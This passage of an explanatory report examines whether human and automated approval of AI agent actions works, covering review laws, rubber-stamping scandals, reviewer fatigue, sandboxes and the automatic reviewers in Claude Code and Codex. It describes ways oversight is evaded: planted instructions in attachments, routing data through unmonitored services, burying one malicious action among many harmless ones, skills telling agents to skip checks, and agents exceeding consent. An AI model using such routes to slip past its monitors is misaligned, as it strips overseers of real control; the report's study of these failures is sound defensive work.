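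The ledger also didn't help with the most complicated cases. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they used the ledger or the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and that a diagram or a step-by-step explanation might work better.

The statements in the study were all correct, but in real use a program would have to produce them. Hossain and colleagues built one that records which files the agent reads and writes, so that it can trace where the contents of an attachment came from. It relies on these records rather than the agent's account of its work. In a separate test, it detected 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. When it was prevented from keeping track of earlier steps, it detected only 16 of the 80 cumulative violations.

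The same program can block a request without asking anyone. In tests with two small AI models under attack, blocking reduced the runs in which a harmful action took place from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. When the program can't trace a file's history, it reports the answer as unknown. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a person with an explanation of what is missing.

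A program like this can connect only the steps it has a record of. When some records were missing, the program detected 51 of the 80 cumulative violations. If an agent moved the invoice rows through an outside service that the program couldn't monitor, the person approving the email might again see only an ordinary file going to an approved auditor.

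## What the law and workplaces make of a human sign-off

Courts and regulators were deciding what counts as a real human decision before AI agents became common. Their rules mostly concern decisions about people, such as refusing a loan or dismissing a worker, so they don't normally cover a programmer who approves `npm test`. But they could cover an agent that sorts job applications and asks a manager to confirm each rejection.

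### What a reviewer must be able to do

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Under 2017 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a company can't avoid this rule by having an employee click to confirm each decision if the employee routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result. The guidelines, which Rijo (2026) summarises in *Explaining automated decision-making*, require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

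Other laws now contain similar tests.

| Law | What the reviewer needs or must do | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2017 guidelines | Authority and competence to change the decision; attention to all relevant data | Since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The means to understand and monitor the system, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias | From December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products |
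| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with draft guidance | A real review before the decision takes effect; training, discretion and authority; attention to the relevant data | Since February 2026 |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Knowledge of how to interpret the output; analysis of it and other relevant information; authority to change the decision | From January 2027 |

Article 14 of the AI Act covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so most coding agents fall outside it. Companies originally had to comply from August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed the deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for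 those embedded in products. The deadline was moved partly because the technical standards for applying the requirements weren't ready.

Article 14 names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires developers to build systems so that overseers can "remain aware" of it. Awareness alone is probably a weak remedy, just as urging Mackworth's clock-watchers to concentrate was. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks list overseers' duties but contain little about whether people can realistically carry them out at each decision.

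British law is more explicit about token reviewers. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the phrase in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the draft, the reviewer must meet the ICO's criteria for every decision, early enough to change the result. Having designed the system doesn't count, and neither do occasional spot checks, because the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement.

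Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes California's three-part definition of human involvement. The state narrowed the rules after broad criticism of an earlier draft. They now apply only when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement that meets this definition.

### Signatures that didn't count

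In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. So a score can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a loan officer makes the final choice. But the court didn't say how often a lender would have to follow a score for its reliance to count as strong.

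A Dutch appeal court looked more closely at what human reviewers had done when Uber closed the accounts of four drivers its software had flagged for fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber argued that two members of its risk team had made the final decision in each case, under protocols that required them to consider other facts. In April 2023 the court found that three of the four decisions were solely automated. The protocols weren't enough without evidence that staff had followed them, and Uber hadn't shown how its staff had influenced the decisions. In the fourth case Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, and the court accepted that a person had been involved.

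The Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine, €824,990,000, on Uber for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The case is less informative about weak review because the decisions involved no human, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has appealed.

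The ICO found nominal review in recruitment too. Most of the employers it spoke to thought their software only supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested otherwise. In a case study from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, software marks job candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicks the button each time. One manager's review can therefore be meaningful for some candidates and nominal for others.

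The privacy group EPIC fears a "massive loophole" in the British guidance, because a company could have someone press a button while the software makes the real decision. The ICO's case study rules this out in principle, but a rejected candidate will rarely know whether the manager read the application or only glanced at its colour.

### Numbers the laws leave out

None of these laws sets a maximum number of approvals per person, a minimum time for each or a detection rate that reviewers must reach. Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to a numerical standard. With some exceptions, it requires at least two people to verify a match from certain systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to state how accurate their systems are, but it has no equivalent requirement for the people who oversee them.

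In 2019 the ICO wanted organisations' monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). Such a flag could be a useful reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that the reviewer was careless, since a careful reviewer of a very accurate system would also agree with it nearly every time. The ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), recommends tracking how often reviewers change automated decisions that people have challenged. A high rate suggests that the system is making mistakes, while a low rate could mean that the system is good or that the reviewers defer to it.

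There are reasons not to write a minimum review time into law. A simple case may need ten seconds and a difficult one an hour, and reviewers could meet the minimum just by waiting. But regulators can use review times as evidence. If a manager rejected 200 candidates in five minutes, it would be hard to argue that they had considered all the relevant data about each one.

The lack of any limit on volume is a bigger problem when the law also requires a review of every decision. An employer with 10,000 applications would need 500 hours to give each one three minutes. The ICO says employers can either review every candidate properly or admit that the decision is automated and give candidates the legal safeguards, which include information about the decision, a chance to respond to it and a human review on request.

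That choice gives companies a reason to claim that a person was involved. In Britain, meaningful human involvement exempts a decision from these safeguards, and in California it removes the duty to notify people and let them opt out. If a nominal reviewer is accepted as a real one, a rejected candidate gets neither a careful decision nor those protections, and would have been better off with an openly automated system.

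### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had been rejecting claims without opening patients' files. A program called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for it. When the two didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor to sign the denial. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They could sign denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took 10 seconds.

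Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx sped up payment for routine, low-cost procedures, that the reviews came after treatment, and that the program simply matched codes and didn't use AI. If the matching rules were right, most of the denials may have been correct under the patients' plans. But state laws and the plans' own terms often required a doctor to judge whether care was medically necessary, and nobody can make that judgment in 1.2 seconds without opening the patient's file.

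Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the lawsuit and let the rest proceed. One dispute was whether Cigna could rely on the program when its plans promised a decision by a medical director. The doctors' signatures didn't settle that question in Cigna's favour, but they helped the company deny insurance claims in bulk as long as nobody examined the process.

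The Cigna doctors had formal authority to approve a claim, but the process gave them little reason or opportunity to use it. The program had already made the medical judgment, and the batch screen didn't show them the patient's record. A second ProPublica report, in 2024, described pressure on another group of Cigna doctors, who reviewed requests for treatment. A former medical director said managers tracked how fast doctors worked and that nurses' case summaries sometimes contained serious errors. Checking the original record took longer and lowered a doctor's productivity score. Cigna replied that it expected thorough and independent reviews and didn't let doctors rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation.

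### Foreclosure papers signed unread

American mortgage companies had used a similar process to repossess homes. In many states, a company that wanted to foreclose had to give the court an affidavit, a sworn statement from someone with personal knowledge of the loan. After the housing crash of 2007 and 2008, the companies needed huge numbers of these. In depositions in 2009 and 2010, an employee of GMAC Mortgage testified to signing about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one a minute in a normal working month. Although the affidavits stated otherwise, the employee didn't read them in full, check the attached documents or sign in front of a notary. The press called this "robo-signing".

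Like Cigna's doctors, the signers relied on others' work. Law firms and other staff prepared the papers, and the signers assumed they were accurate. A signer who investigated each loan would have fallen far behind. Signers could technically refuse, but they often lacked the information to know which papers to refuse.

Federal regulators reviewed 14 mortgage companies and reported in April 2011 that signers often lacked personal knowledge of what they had sworn to. Most borrowers in the sampled files were seriously behind on their payments, but some foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had filed for bankruptcy or was keeping to a new repayment plan. A careful signer might have caught these cases. The rest would have turned out the same whether or not anyone had read the papers, which helps explain how the practice continued for so long.

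In 2012 the five largest mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. It covered working conditions that the AI laws leave vague. The companies had to give staff reasonable time to check sworn documents, stop paying incentives that encouraged haste, and test a sample of affidavits at least every quarter. The settlement also limited the share of documents that could contain errors. Regulators can therefore set measurable standards for a sign-off, though here they did so only after a scandal. It is also easier to check an affidavit against loan records than to decide whether an agent's command was safe.

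### Who benefits from a weak reviewer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and correcting for its biases. He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer concerns about a dubious algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

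Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, but doesn't conclude that agencies should remove human overseers. The public could then review that case before the agency adopted the system. For AI agents, the equivalent would be to test whether people can catch harmful requests before relying on them to do so. Anthropic's planted-command experiment was such a test, and per-step approval did badly in it.

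The strength of Green's argument depends on what would happen without the requirement. If a government would otherwise have abandoned the algorithm, a nominal reviewer has made things worse. If it would have used the algorithm without a reviewer, even a reviewer who catches one error in ten is an improvement, unless that reviewer has displaced a better safeguard. The British and Californian rules show how this displacement can happen.

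In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. She compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator is the person closest to the accident but may have had little control over what led to it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the Air France crash of 2009, in which accounts of human error drew attention away from how the technology had shaped the operators' choices.

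The 2018 death of a pedestrian in Arizona partly fits this pattern. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit her while the safety driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause but also faulted Uber for doing too little about automation complacency. The driver had a duty to watch the road, so blaming them wasn't simply unfair, but Uber had given one person a long, monotonous watching task of the kind that people are known to do badly.

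A programmer who approves a destructive command, as most of Anthropic's testers did, could end up in the same position. When most people would make a mistake under the same conditions, punishing the person who made it will prevent few future ones.

### What a named approver still adds

Defenders of sign-offs can reply that, besides helping to detect errors, a signature creates a record, gives somebody a duty and identifies someone the people affected can challenge. The scandals support this. Lawyers exposed robo-signing because courts required a named person to swear to each affidavit, and that person could be questioned under oath. ProPublica could work out the 1.2-second average because Cigna kept records of its doctors' denials. If software had issued both companies' decisions with no human name attached, there would have been no false claim of review to expose, and perhaps less reason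 to investigate.

A duty can also change behaviour before anything goes wrong. Unlike a program, a doctor can lose their licence, which gives them a reason to refuse to sign. But that threat did not stop the Cigna doctors, and it may work poorly when an employer sets the pace and a careless signature is rarely punished. People who are blamed for harmful approvals but not for needless refusals will also tend to refuse too much.

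Appeals can correct mistakes that the first reviewer missed, and the person who appeals can supply information the system never had. Under the British rules, a company must normally respond within one month. But appeals protect only the people who make them. In an internal document that ProPublica obtained, Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal denials made through PxDx. If that is right, 95 of every 100 wrongful denials would stand even if every appeal succeeded. Appeals also can't restore a database that an agent has deleted.

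The person who approves an AI decision isn't necessarily held responsible for it, either. The Dutch authority fined Uber, not its employees. Hodge (2026), in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, reports that the ICO holds companies responsible for protecting personal data even when their AI acts autonomously. An employer therefore can't assume that this responsibility shifts to an employee who approves an agent's action.

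A record's contents determine whether it helps to assign responsibility fairly. Suppose an agent deletes customer records and the log records only that a named employee approved the command at 3:02 pm. The company could use that entry to blame the employee. If the log also shows that this was the employee's 140th prompt of the day, that they answered in one second, and that they saw the command described as "clean up old files", it is also evidence about the company's process. The ICO is developing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Its call for evidence on AI agents, which closed on 20 November 2026, covered both logging and who is legally responsible for an agent's use of personal data, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026).

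## Asking people less often

A person can check only so many requests carefully in a day, and every needless prompt uses time and attention that a dangerous one may need. Hossain and colleagues measured median times of 16.3 seconds per prompt with a short description and 33.2 seconds with a screen that explained the combined effect of the steps. At those rates, a developer with 200 prompts a day would spend about 54 minutes on the short version or 111 minutes on the fuller one. To offer the better screen without taking more of the developer's day, a company would have to remove about half of the prompts.

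These totals are rough, and people can answer faster. If they took 8 seconds per prompt, as Yan's participants did, 200 prompts would take only 27 minutes.

It is harder to show that people who see fewer prompts read each one more carefully. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that if reviewers' capacity is fixed, selecting fewer cases for review lets them give each one more attention. But the author calls this benefit a design claim and hasn't measured how deeply reviewers read or how many defects they miss.

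### A model in which more questions let more danger through

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turned this idea into a simulation. A program scores each of an agent's actions for risk, lets low-scoring actions run and refers the rest to a person. The person's reliability, meaning their chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on how many requests they have reviewed:

reliability after *l* reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *l* − *C*))

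If the reviewer's capacity, *C*, is 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each further review, falling to 50% at review 50 and to its floor of 20% at review 65.

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by coding agents and varied how many the program referred.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to refer | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the program refers everything |
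| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the program refers fewer actions, it lets some dangerous ones run without review, but the person reaches the other dangerous ones sooner, while still fairly reliable. If the program refers all 125 actions to someone with a capacity of 25, that person spends almost half of the session at the 20% floor.

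An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. In the simulation, a program that refers 88% of routine actions to the reviewer tires them so much that the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. If the program refers only 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before anything visibly fails.

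Turan's result follows from an assumed curve, as the paper states. No human reviewers took part, and a curve this steep will make referring every action to a person look unwise. Measured detection rates also didn't start near 100%. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions, and people asked to approve every action in Yan's experiment refused about 60% of the unauthorised ones, although 18 prompts would be well within a capacity of 25. If a reviewer's detection rate starts at 17% and falls to 5%, keeping them fresh throughout a session can recover at most 12 percentage points. Fewer prompts over several months might also raise the starting rate, but nobody has tested this.

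Turan labelled two thirds of the 125 actions as dangerous, so the model also leaves out how hard it is to spot something rare. The model gives a good reason to measure how reliability changes with the number of prompts, but a company can't use it to decide how many prompts to show.

### Asking only when the stakes are high

The usual proposal is to refer an action to a person if it is irreversible or could do serious harm. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also proposes doing so when the agent is unsure what the user wants, its costs are mounting, or its behaviour looks unusual. The interviews and survey by Salerno and colleagues suggest that users have similar concerns, since they care whether they can undo an action and work out afterwards what happened.

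Some users already divide their attention this way. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro lets the automatic reviewer check all coding but personally checks each comment on a colleague's work before the agent sends it. A cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto goes back to checking every call when the agent works on live infrastructure. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, so their examples show that the arrangement can work but not that it is common or safe.

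Showing a person only the riskier requests also makes harmful ones more common among those they see. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a filter sends the reviewer a tenth of all requests, including 90% of the harmful ones. About 1 in 111 of the requests they see would then be harmful. The imaginary reviewer from the discussion of rare dangers caught 44% of harmful requests when they saw everything. With the filter, they would catch about 83% of the harmful requests they saw, or 75% of all harmful requests. If the filter sent them only half of the harmful requests, they would catch about 37% of the total, which is less than they caught without a filter. Both results are somewhat optimistic, because a filter keeps the harmless requests that look most dangerous, and those are the hardest to tell from harmful ones.

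The benefit depends on how well the filter selects what people review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

Deciding which commands need approval by their wording is unreliable. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to remove old build files and rebuild a program. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another the project's settings make it delete the source code and its entire history. A filter that treats the command as routine would let it run in both projects.

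### Approving a plan

Approving one plan can replace dozens of permission prompts, and the user does it while thinking about the whole task. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, though probably for reasons of taste as well as safety.

A user who approves a plan in Claude Code also decides, with the same keypress, how closely the work will be checked. The first option is normally "Yes, and use auto mode", which accepts the plan and hands later decisions to the automatic reviewer. If the user started the session with permission bypassing available, the first option instead switches off nearly all further prompts. According to Anthropic's page on permission modes, the chosen mode determines what Claude Code asks about from then on.

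Reviewers also can't tell from the plan what the agent will come across later. In the invoice example, "add up the invoices and email the totals to the auditor" would have been a good plan. The trouble began when the agent read an attacker's note halfway through. Plan approval can catch a bad approach, but another safeguard is needed for actions that depart from the plan.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

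A sandbox limits what an agent can do, whether or not anyone is paying attention. In OpenAI's Codex, the operating system enforces these limits on the user's own machine. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the safety features of AI agents, lists a similar sandbox for Claude Code that reduces the number of approval prompts. The user sets a few limits in advance, and most actions then need no decision.

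Whoever sets the boundary has to predict what the agent will need. If the boundary is too tight, the user keeps getting harmless requests and may remove it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide recommends small extensions, such as adding one scratch folder or allowing the exact command `cargo test`, and warns against allowing everything that begins with `python`. Claude Code can grant even narrower network access, letting a single command reach the sites it names and ending that access afterwards.

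A sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it. An agent allowed to edit a project can also ruin it. Trębacz and colleagues point out that OpenAI's automatic reviewer doesn't check actions that stay within the sandbox. That is acceptable if the user can restore the files.

### Making actions undoable

If an action is easy to reverse, a person doesn't have to judge it in advance. Yan suggests giving the user a short countdown to cancel such an action and the option to undo it later. People would then need to step in only when they objected to an action, though they would have to notice it in time.

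Wu, Chen and colleagues go further and let each command run before it is approved or blocked. Their system, Caper, saves a copy of the agent's working environment, then disconnects the environment from the network and runs the command in it. A separate AI model then gets a short report of what happened, such as which files the command changed and whether it tried to contact another computer. The changes stay if the model allows the command; otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why the command was blocked.

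Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and 102 "safe twins" with the same command but a harmless tool. Caper allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the safe ones. When the same model saw the full conversation but no report of the effects, harm occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and the model blocked 61.8% of the safe ones. Without the report, it had no good way to tell the twins apart, so blocking more dangerous tasks meant blocking more safe ones too.

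A person looking at a permission prompt has the same problem. The prompt would be far easier to answer if it included a test result, such as "this command deleted 214 source files in a test copy", instead of only the command. However, Wu and colleagues tested AI reviewers, not people.

Undo also has limits, since restoring a folder doesn't recall an email or a stolen password. For this reason, Caper keeps the network off during the trial run, so it can't fully test an action meant to reach another service. A malicious tool might also detect the trial and do nothing harmful until it ends. Messages, payments and uploads are hard to undo, so they are good candidates for the few prompts that remain.

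### Rules people set in advance

Yan tested standing rules by having 35 people choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They then supervised the same simulated day as the people who approved every action and the people for whom a model handled the routine ones.

| | Approved every action | A model filtered the actions | Set their own rules |
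| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unauthorised actions approved, out of those shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Unauthorised actions that ran, out of all of them | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Most rules therefore only postponed the decision until a prompt appeared, and people then approved 133 of the 199 unauthorised actions they saw. Their "allow" rules let through another 15.

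The 66.8% isn't a fair comparison on its own, because people who chose "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, so the prompts went to people who were less opposed to begin with. The share of all unauthorised actions that ran avoids this problem because it also counts the actions that a "never" rule blocked. That share was still 20 percentage points higher than in the group asked to approve every action.

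The assignment wasn't fully random either. Yan randomly assigned people to the three groups, then recruited more people for the rule-setting group alone because it was too small. Only 16 of its 35 members came from the first stage. Those 16 blocked 25 percentage points fewer unauthorised actions than the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval: 10 to 40 points). The later recruits therefore didn't create the result, though 16 people is a small group.

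It isn't clear why setting rules made people more permissive. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the real dangers. A lack of firm views doesn't fully explain it, because people approved 24 of the 56 actions that matched ones they had earlier said an assistant should never take. People in all three groups reported a high degree of control.

The result also gives some reason to doubt that fewer prompts make people more careful, since neither group with about ten prompts did better than the group with 18. These numbers are all small, so cutting prompts from 200 to 20 might have a different effect.

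"Never" was the useful answer in one category, requests to read private information. All of these requests were unauthorised, so the rule would have blocked them without blocking anything authorised, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. They couldn't have known in advance that every request would be unauthorised. Yan suggests narrower rules based on experience, such as allowing messages to a person the user has approved several times and asking about anyone new.

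Programmers often write much broader rules. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It is unclear from the post whether these are shares of all active users or of those who had written a rule. Unlike a single browser setting for cookies, one such rule can let an agent delete a database. Claude Code now ignores such rules while the automatic reviewer is on.

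Rules written by other people can also affect how often an agent asks. Many agents load "skills", shared files of instructions for a kind of task, which the user may never have read. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, studied 1.53 million skills and estimated that about one in 17 contains an instruction to skip a check, for example by proceeding without asking. The estimate is approximate because it comes from a program whose labels matched human labels about 80% of the time. In a sample they checked by hand, 70.1% of such lines applied unconditionally. A skill can't switch off a prompt that the software enforces, but it can lead the agent to avoid triggering one or to skip a question it would otherwise have chosen to ask.

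### How an automatic reviewer decides

Anthropic introduced an automatic reviewer for Claude Code in March 2026, and OpenAI released one for Codex in April. The two work similarly but receive different evidence.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it reviews | Most shell commands, network requests and actions outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| What it sees | The user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's written instructions | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, its actions and their results |
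| What the developer keeps from it | The agent's own prose and the results of its actions | The agent's hidden reasoning |
| When repeated blocks stop it | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session, the user gets prompts again | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, the agent's turn ends |

Anthropic explained in March that Claude Code's reviewer works in two stages. The first is a quick check that answers only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. Both stages are meant to stop actions such as destroying data, exposing secrets and weakening security. When an action is blocked, the agent is told and normally tries a safer way to do the job, so most blocks don't interrupt the user.

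In OpenAI's snapshot, 720 actions would have paused for a person's approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found another way. After the other three, it stopped to ask the user, who was therefore interrupted three times instead of 720.

Anthropic tested its reviewer on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents and found a false alarm rate of 0.4%. The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Adding the second stage to the quick check cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses among the 52 actions from 6.6% to 17%.

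OpenAI reports that its reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial cases where an agent went too far, and 0.7% of artificial cases where an attacker's planted instructions had misled the agent. The reviewer also refused 0.9% of the real requests that users had approved. The companies used different test cases, so these rates don't show which reviewer is better.

Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, so that 10,000 actions include ten harmful ones. At Anthropic's published rates, its reviewer would block about eight of those ten, along with about 40 harmless actions, so about five out of six blocks would be mistakes. A person who had to deal with every block might soon stop taking them seriously, but an agent can simply retry.

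In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hadn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history.

Tests by outsiders have given mixed results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's reviewer with artificial attacks. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In the test with the disguised tools, Wu and colleagues found that harm still occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with Claude Code's reviewer, compared with 71.6% with no reviewer. They ran the reviewer on an OpenAI model and used an agent that wasn't Anthropic's, so the result doesn't measure what Anthropic's customers get. It does show how little a reviewer can do when the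 danger isn't in the text it reads. When Wu and colleagues replaced the reviewer with Caper and kept the same models, harm occurred in 6.9% of the tasks.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to attack agents with planted instructions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the reviewer on. But even without it, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. The reviewer in Codex seems to have made a larger difference, since attacks on OpenAI's model succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with the reviewer on. OpenAI has since released a new version.

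### Who is in control when a model approves

Anthropic made its reviewer the default in Claude Code in August 2026 and announced in October that most of its other Claude apps would also use it by default for new sessions. Anthropic says Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. For a growing number of people, a model now approves the agent's actions unless they opt out.

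These people are arguably still in control. They can write rules that block an action in every mode or always bring a prompt, and someone who writes three careful rules may well have more influence over an agent than someone who presses Yes 200 times a day. They can also see what the reviewer has blocked. If they tell the agent "don't push", meaning don't send changes to the shared copy, the reviewer treats that as a limit. The limit can disappear if the software shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything important. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy and lets users replace it. Its guide calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox stays the same.

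But most of the rules come from the developer. Anthropic's reviewer blocks more than 40 kinds of action by default, and few users are likely to read the list. Users can't change how many actions must be blocked before Claude Code asks them. The developer also decides how much risk to accept in exchange for fewer interruptions, and it profits when agents do more work.

Users may not know that a model is deciding. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but the chatbot still created an email draft without asking. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so they had no way to insist on being asked. Michael and Roesner conclude that agents often make people choose between constant prompts and automatic reviewers they can barely inspect or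 adjust, and that the prompts create an "appearance" of control. The products may have changed since, but a chatbot should ask before it uses a permission set to "Needs approval".

The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the agent. Each company has used its own models both to run agents and to check them. If training has taught both models to interpret "clean up" too broadly, the review adds little. The reviewer's tendency to infer consent that wasn't given closely resembles the overeagerness it is supposed to catch. Giving the reviewer a different job and different information from the agent should help, and Anthropic found that its reviewer did worse when it could read the agent's explanations. Neither company has published how often the agent and the reviewer make the same mistake. Trębacz and colleagues say their reviewer isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides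 its intentions.

Under British draft guidance on decisions about people, setting rules in advance would not count as human involvement in each decision. That seems right for agents too. A person who sets the rules has some control over the agent, but it would be misleading to say they approved its actions.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person can "independently see into the loop". Seeing the exceptions the reviewer blocked isn't enough, because its mistakes are among the actions it allowed. In the example above, about two harmful actions in 10,000 would get through, and a person who checked 100 of the allowed actions at random would have only a 2% chance of finding either. Planting known harmful actions would reveal the miss rate much faster, as it does for human reviewers, and the test would be more convincing if someone other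 than the developer chose them.
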